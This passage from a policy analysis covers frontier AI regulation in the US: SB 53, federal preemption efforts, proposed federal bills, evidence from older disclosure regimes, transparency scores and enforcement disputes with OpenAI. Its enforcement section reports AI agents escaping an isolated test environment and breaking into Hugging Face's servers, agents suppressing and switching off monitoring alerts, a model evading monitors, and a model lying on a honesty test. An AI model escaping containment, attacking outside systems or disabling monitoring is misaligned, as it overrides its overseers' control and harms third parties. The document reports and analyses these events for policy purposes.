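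The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would displace conflicting state laws. The administration was thus at least willing to consider a disclosure duty imposed by a federal agency, although it also asked the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure laws that might violate free speech.

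Little seems to have come of this plan. The FCC's 90 days would start only when Commerce published its list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list was more than a month overdue. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) named an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws, but not an FCC standard.

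The FTC proposed the statement and asked for comments on it in July. The statement named Colorado's AI Act, which covers discrimination by AI systems, as the kind of law that federal rules could override. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the proposal concerns systems whose makers distort their answers toward undisclosed aims, which has little to do with safety frameworks. In response to the proposal, the privacy group EPIC said that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or an agency using a power that Congress gave it, so a president cannot repeal SB 53 by executive order.

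Political pressure may have achieved more than the executive order's legal provisions. In 2026 a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, failed in the state senate after a letter from the administration (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But Colorado's governor began campaigning to amend the act before the order was issued, so the lawsuits are at most part of the explanation.

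The March 2026 framework asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* summarises its argument that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and therefore outside the states' role. States could keep general child-protection laws, but could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If a hacker used a model to attack a hospital, a state could prosecute the hacker, who may live abroad, but not the developer whose careless safeguards had helped him.

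#### Voluntary testing and the accord

The June 2026 order set up a voluntary system in which developers share frontier models with the government for security tests before release. Koonin notes that, under its terms, the order cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing, and that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

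The accord is the best evidence that voluntary commitments can move faster than law, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But it carries no penalty, and a company that openly withdrew from it probably would not break the existing law on deceptive practices, though one that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might. Voluntary commitments are weakest when a company has the most to gain by abandoning them, such as when an auditor's objection would delay a model that rivals are about to match.

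#### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released an earlier draft for comment, the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

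For three years, no state could enforce a law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people offer and use AI after its release, which is close to the division that Perault and Ramaswamy want. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most. It also warns that many laws would be hard to classify. If a state required companies to make chatbots safer for the public, for instance, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development or use.

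The draft would still impose special duties on developers. It would replace the state requirements with similar federal ones, including public frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would go further than Illinois on audits. A licensed outside organisation would check whether a large developer was complying and whether its precautions were adequate, first within a year of enactment and then every six months. The draft would also help officials by requiring developers to report stolen model weights even if no one had yet been hurt, although developers would no longer have to report that a model had deceived them.

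The draft therefore supports the critics' demand for one national rulebook but rejects their claim that these duties are useless paperwork. A company that wants only uniform rules could accept the draft, but one that wants no special duties would be worse off under it than under SB 53.

Its sponsors have since retreated on preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would limit the ban on state rules to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand on these subjects too, so the federal rule would become a minimum and states could again adopt different rules above it. Industry would lose much of the uniformity it wanted, and states would keep the power to act when Congress is slow.

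### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a middle position called entity-based regulation. The law would apply to large AI companies and cover their risky activities as a whole, rather than particular models or uses. This would spare small developers and ordinary users but still place duties on the leading companies before anyone was harmed.

Opponents of these duties think thresholds based on training computation pick out the wrong models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Thresholds are also hard to apply. A state has to decide whether to count the computation a developer uses to produce artificial training data, or on a training run that fails and starts again. If two states decide differently, the same model may be covered in one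 and exempt in the other. And some dangers don't come from a model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a spy who steals a new training method.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They note that regulators can approve each drug because drugs do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory, but supervise banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's continued work against new attacks.

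Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and lawyers can argue over whether an updated model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead that developers report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities found in any model they are training, storing or using. Under that rule, Calder would have had to report on its model while only its own engineers were using it.

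A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related firms as one. Small companies whose models become dangerous are harder to deal with. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty.

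Entity-based regulation also leaves open how strict the law should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some transparency requirement is prudent, but their framework could equally support constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. They don't rule out state laws either.

Legislators have begun to combine spending tests with computing thresholds, and which developers a law covers depends on how it does so. SB 53 does not cover a hypothetical laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on frontier research last year, earned $30 million, and used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, because the model is below the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also exempt it. Even if the laboratory's next model passed 10^26 operations, it would stay out of that act's tier for large developers, which requires revenue above $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover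 the laboratory on spending alone. AB 1 would also cover it, with a threshold of 10^25 operations and a $100 million spending test.

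## Whether publication changes what companies do

People who want to start with disclosure expect published safety reports to make developers more careful. Supporters of binding directives doubt this will happen soon enough, and opponents of special duties doubt it will happen at all. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence still comes from decades of research on restaurants, hospitals and factories.

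### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television channel showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County ordered restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades from 16 January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results, so economists could compare hygiene before and after the change.

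In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used records from 1996 to 1998: every hygiene inspection in the county, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants from confidential tax data, and monthly hospital admissions across California. They concluded that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

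The hospital finding is the main evidence that restaurants improved their hygiene. Inspectors might have raised scores out of leniency, because a bad grade could now drive away a restaurant's customers, but leniency would not have reduced hospital admissions.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators often cited the fall in illness as a reason. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, also accepted this evidence at first. While designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and King County, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much for the trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009.

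The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which had peaked in Southern California around 1994. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies, and found nearly the same apparent effect there.

They also found a flaw in the calculation. Jin and Leslie had compared the change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere in California, using other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a further check. Their equation assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one fell and the other rose. When the rest of Southern California is the comparison, correcting this error changes the estimate from a fall of about 24% to a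 rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The result still depends on which counties and diseases are compared. The corrected method gives a fall of about 18% where grades were compulsory, relative to the rest of California and using the original list of diseases. Adding campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of food-borne illness, reduces the estimate to about 10%, which could easily be due to chance. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the fall relative to central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens.

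In a working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that study designs that avoid false positives are too weak to detect even a substantial effect on illness. The grades may therefore have prevented illness, but nobody has shown that they did.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, which reports a later experiment in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

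The Los Angeles case bears on whether a disclosure law needs to make display mandatory. Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so their restaurants received the same grade card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose almost as much in those cities as where display was mandatory. Good restaurants may have chosen to display the card because it was standard and trustworthy, consistent with the unravelling argument. Restaurants may also have expected display to become mandatory soon, as it usually did within a year.

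### Heart surgeons and their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that a formula misses, and can improve a published score by turning down patients with those risks.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 10 unusually frail ones, of whom 15% die. The overall death rate is 2.4%. If the formula for the published rate does not account for frailty, the surgeon can cut that rate to 1% by refusing to operate on the frail patients, without becoming any better at surgery.

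David Dranove and colleagues looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national data on patients in Medicare, the US health programme for older people. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the report cards appeared, surgeons and hospitals in the two states shifted surgery toward healthier patients. The cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance care became more expensive and patients fared worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

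An AI developer can drop a test that could produce an alarming result, much as a surgeon can turn away high-risk patients. It can also stop attacking its own model before an attack succeeds. SB 53 allows both because it does not prescribe any tests.

### Toxic releases

Factories have even more control over what they report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created the inventory in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a certain amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The law that created the inventory does not limit the releases.

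Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Investors may have contributed to the decline. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

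Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in reported releases was real. A factory may estimate its releases instead of measuring them, so it can report a lower figure by changing its method. It can also stop reporting a chemical by keeping its use just below the reporting threshold, even though it still pollutes. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that factories dropping below the threshold could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

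In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the emissions companies reported with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Reported drops did not always match drops in the readings. They also looked at the first digits of the figures, because in data of this kind 1 should be the most common, 2 the next most common, and so on. The monitors' readings fitted this pattern, but companies' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some of those reports were inaccurate.

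The real part of the decline may also have had other causes. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and soon afterwards the EPA began asking companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 of the chemicals. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, so researchers can't compare states with and without it.

Of the three cases, the inventory is the closest to a system card. County inspectors grade restaurants, and states calculate surgeons' death rates from hospital records, but factories estimate their own releases. AI developers likewise choose their own tests, usually run most of them and write up the results. Unlike AI developers, though, factories all have to report the same measurement, in pounds of a named chemical.

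### When readers use what companies publish

Fung, Graham and Weil, who described the action cycle, argue in their 2007 book, *Full Disclosure*, that disclosure succeeds when people routinely use the information to make decisions and companies routinely track and respond to those decisions. Readers must therefore care about the information, understand it, receive it when they are choosing, and have a real alternative. Shen and colleagues note that Fung, Graham and Weil analysed 18 disclosure policies and found many of them ineffective or even counterproductive.

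Restaurant grades fit these conditions so well that Fung, Graham and Weil used them as a model. But they relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence, as Ho and colleagues point out, and the most important result from that evidence is now in doubt.

Disclosure has had weaker effects elsewhere. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only to a minimal extent. In another study, published school grades affected local house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much from year to year.

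Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in their 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure requirements usually fail because lawmakers, companies and readers must all do difficult jobs well, and they rarely do. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them properly, and readers must have the time to study them and the expertise to use them. Most people facing an unfamiliar choice would rather have advice than data. Each new form may look like a small, harmless addition to lawmakers, but people receive so many that they ignore most of them. Shen and colleagues give the example of US federal home loans, which come with 50 different disclosure forms and still leave borrowers exposed to predatory lenders.

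Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that a simpler form can make a complicated decision simple. They once accepted the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a successful simplification, but by 2014 they too were sceptical of the reported 20% fall in illness.

Much of their criticism concerns ordinary people who must read and act on a disclosure themselves. It applies less to AI safety reports, whose likely readers include security researchers, insurers, journalists and officials. Shen and colleagues recommend writing AI disclosure rules for such intermediaries, who can explain technical documents to everyone else. But even expert readers need reports they can compare and a way to make developers respond.

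### How AI disclosures fare

Developers now publish far more about each model than they did two years ago. The report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessments and benchmark results. The one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had more than 200 pages and included an analysis by a psychologist, according to a blog post for software testers by Workroom Productions (2026). An expert can learn much more from the longer document but will find it harder to compare with another company's.

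Some intermediaries try to help readers compare companies' reports. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the reports on 28 models into trading cards that show each model's abilities, its safety evidence and what its report omits. But no intermediary can work out which of two models is safer if the companies ran different tests. For example, an engineer can't tell which model more often helps criminals write malware unless both companies tried the same requests in the same way.

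It is also unclear who will act on the reports. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, Bhumika Nebhnani, a public policy student at Georgetown University, quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who says that SB 53 will work only if state agencies have the capacity to evaluate the reports they receive. Nebhnani suggests that officials should check developers' assessments against independent benchmarks and order more tests or safeguards where necessary, but SB 53 does not give them the power to order either.

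Customers may not act on disclosures either. Nebhnani also quotes Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, on a California law that makes companion chatbots disclose that they are AI. People who choose to talk to a chatbot already know what it is, so the notice may have little effect on them. A software firm looking for a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws may read a warning about a model's hacking abilities as a recommendation.

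Nobody seems to have measured whether a developer's share price, insurance costs or sales respond to its safety reports, as Hamilton did for factories. The closest work is a series of studies on how much companies disclose when researchers rank them.

### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company meets an indicator if it has disclosed a specific piece of information, such as the sources of its training data, the results of its safety tests or the number of people who use its model. Researchers show each company its provisional scores, and the company can contest them or disclose more.

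| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents, collected by researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' own searches for six |

The rise in 2024 shows that outside pressure can lead companies to disclose more. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports, each disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators. Some revealed for the first time how much computation they used to train their main models.

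The gain did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in score since 2024 for six companies, and all six fell: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Part of the decline comes from changes to the test. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers updated the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies with low scores, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each.

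Some of the decline was real. In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not, although its overall score was among the highest. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Harder indicators alone would not explain this change in order, since all six companies were scored on the same ones.

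The scores suggest which pressures companies feel. The top three in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do before buying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. This may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

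Companies usually published some safety test results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not how well it behaves. A developer can earn a point for revealing how it pays the people who label its data, even if the pay is very low. IBM's score of 95 shows that it was the most open of the 13 companies, but not that its models were the safest.

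### What the safety frameworks promise

Readers can learn more about a company's conduct from its safety framework, because it contains promises about what the company will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who in the company makes and checks the decisions.

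Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard is so demanding; aviation has had many decades to develop its practices. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

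Companies could gain the most in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. Any company can put an executive in charge of risk or ask its internal auditors to check its safety work, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39%. Scoring higher there would require methods that none of the companies has adopted, some of which may not exist.

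Many promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies hedged major decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several judged their risks relative to their competitors', which would allow every company to become less careful as long as the others did too.

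Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so their results could understate or overstate what companies do. A company might run excellent tests that its framework does not mention, or promise tests that it never runs. A legal duty to follow the framework may lower such scores by encouraging companies to promise less.

### Before and after the Californian law

*Silent Revision* appears to be the only study that compares frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect. It traced twelve revisions by seven developers and compared each old commitment with its new version. Companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The company replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates",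 while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

SB 53 has required large developers to justify such changes since 1 January 2026, but the explanations in the revisions studied were no clearer after that date. In the three earlier revisions that came with some explanation, readers could not fully identify 60% of the material changes from what the company said. In the five later revisions, the figure was 67%. The law requires a justification but not a list of changes, so a company can explain its general reasons without mentioning each promise it has weakened.

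These numbers cannot show that the law failed or made things worse. The sample is tiny, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. The share of changes that readers could not fully identify rose from 56% to 67% for Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% for DeepMind. Language models also did much of the classification, and their labels often conflicted on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The study found no published explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, including the one completed in June 2026.

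The same data also contain some evidence in the law's favor. The six revisions completed after 1 January 2026, including xAI's, added 121 commitments, compared with 52 in the six earlier ones. Meta's new framework accounts for 57 of the additions. Of the existing commitments that companies changed, they weakened, removed or moved 72% in the later revisions, compared with 78% in the earlier ones. Frameworks therefore grew while also loosening, and a count cannot show whether the new commitments matter more than the old ones.

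The law has affected what at least one company publishes. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced a separate compliance framework, whose wording on revisions is almost identical to the law's. By July 2026 the framework was in its fourth version. Anthropic published a list of the changes but removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them. It also moved its commitments on security audits from its main safety policy into a compliance document, without telling readers of the main policy where they had gone.

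### More publication and safer conduct

None of these studies shows whether the companies' models became safer. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 95 of every 100 skilled attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The next year, the developer doubles the length of its system card and reports the five failures. If the filter still blocks 95 attempts, the public knows more but is no safer. If it now blocks 99, the public is safer, but the developer might have improved the filter even without the law, because its new model knew more biology.

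No published study seems to have measured whether SB 53 made any developer test more thoroughly, strengthen a safeguard, delay a release or have fewer accidents. The growth of Anthropic's system cards does not show whether the law had an effect, since it began before the law existed and the models also became much more capable. Comparing 2025 with 2026 might also miss part of the law's effect. Developers knew from September 2025 that the law was coming, and some may have changed their practices early, as polluters and food companies did before their first disclosures.

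Researchers could learn more by running the same attacks on every major developer's models each year and comparing developers the law covers with those it does not, though they would still have only a handful of companies to study. They would have to measure precautions, such as how often safeguards fail under attack and how often a bad test result delays a release, because catastrophes are too rare to show whether publication prevents them. Food poisoning is far more common than any disaster SB 53 addresses, yet 26 years of hospital records did not settle whether the restaurant grades prevented it. Outsiders can test a released model's safeguards, but they can learn about delayed releases only from the company, its staff or an auditor.

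## Whether outsiders can check and enforce what is disclosed

SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework legally binding, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. Two disputes with OpenAI in 2026 tested how this works. In one, a watchdog group compared the company's published documents with each other, and in the other, the state demanded private documents. Both disputes still rest on allegations, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing in each.

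### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it treats as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For all but manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model in tier 1 for loss of control is less able than expert humans and deceives only in narrow situations where someone prompts it heavily. A model in tier 3 outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

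In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since May without giving any of them a tier in any category. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

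OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, but its reply does not explain why the tiers are missing. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer document described how its practices fit specific regulations.

Forlini describes the framework as a promise to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, but its wording gives OpenAI more discretion. The company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but never expressly promises to publish a tier. However, it also says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

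The legal question therefore depends on whether OpenAI assigned tiers, which outsiders cannot see. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have broken the duty to publish its results, since a transparency report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that doing so was inappropriate or impracticable.

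That argument would be hard to make about cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. This is close to the framework's description of tier 3, so a careful reader can guess the missing tier. That isn't possible for loss of control. The card reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to, but tier 2 requires a model to do so "reliably" across a variety of tests, and only OpenAI has the evidence to tell whether Astra does.

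California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over the missing tiers. The accusation has not visibly changed OpenAI's reports either. The change log for Astra's system card lists several corrections up to 29 September but no added tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still follows the categories of the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long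 periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders can find such mismatches without special access. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's own publication, gives an example from xAI. In August 2025 the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to coding. In each of these cases the company answered with its own interpretation of its rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before the model is released.

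### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California later said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Skadden, 2025) had noted that a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Senator Wiener said Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

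California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

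The complaint's caption cites two older laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the unfair competition law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers a whole community, such as air pollution from a factory. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

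Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The law could still enter the case, because prosecutors can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under section 17200. But SB 53 would have been a weak basis for this suit, because the state did not consider the attack a reportable incident and the law provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

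OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

### How a safety statement becomes evidence

To prove deception, the state must show what OpenAI told the public, what it did, and that the difference was likely to mislead people. Published safety documents make the first of these easy. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

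If a developer writes that it monitors every test around the clock, and its logs show a weekend when nobody was watching, the state has a strong case. The same logs would prove very little if the developer had written only that it "takes monitoring seriously". The unfair competition law covers statements in blog posts and voluntary policies as well as those in compulsory documents.

The second step usually requires private records. Bonta's investigation was public by early September, when Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed a Politico report. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers could not have learned this number from OpenAI's system cards. The complaint does not claim that all these events were as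 serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

Even subpoenas may produce little. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, an official still could not get a full account four months after the accident, despite having far stronger powers than any reader of a transparency report.

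The state also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta would have had less to cite against a developer that never looked for these problems, which gives developers an incentive not to look. Courts could reduce it by treating prompt, voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

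Bonta can also enforce an agreement that OpenAI signed with him in October 2025. It allowed the company to restructure, and in return OpenAI accepted binding commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* finds that OpenAI has met the agreement's requirements on nonprofit control only minimally. For example, OpenAI had to add one director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it added no more than one. The agreement exists because OpenAI needed to settle its restructuring with the state, so it offers no general way to enforce other developers' promises.

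### When breaking the law pays

A company gains from a breach if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains, p is the chance that the state punishes it, and F is the penalty. Under SB 53, F is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which the fines apply, and a company at that threshold earns it in less than 18 hours. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million takes about 26 minutes.

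Suppose a developer can release a model a month earlier by skipping a safeguard it promised, and the extra month is worth $20 million. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of being fined is one in four, the expected fine is $250,000. Better detection alone cannot make the breach unprofitable, because even a certain fine would leave the developer $19 million ahead. At one-in-four odds, getting caught would have to cost the developer $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25) to cancel out the gain. The $79 million beyond the fine would have to come from cancelled contracts, other lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

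If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million in penalties for three violations, one per release. A court might instead count each of the twelve missing tiers as a violation, which would raise the maximum to $12 million. Either amount would be small for a company that investors valued at $730 billion.

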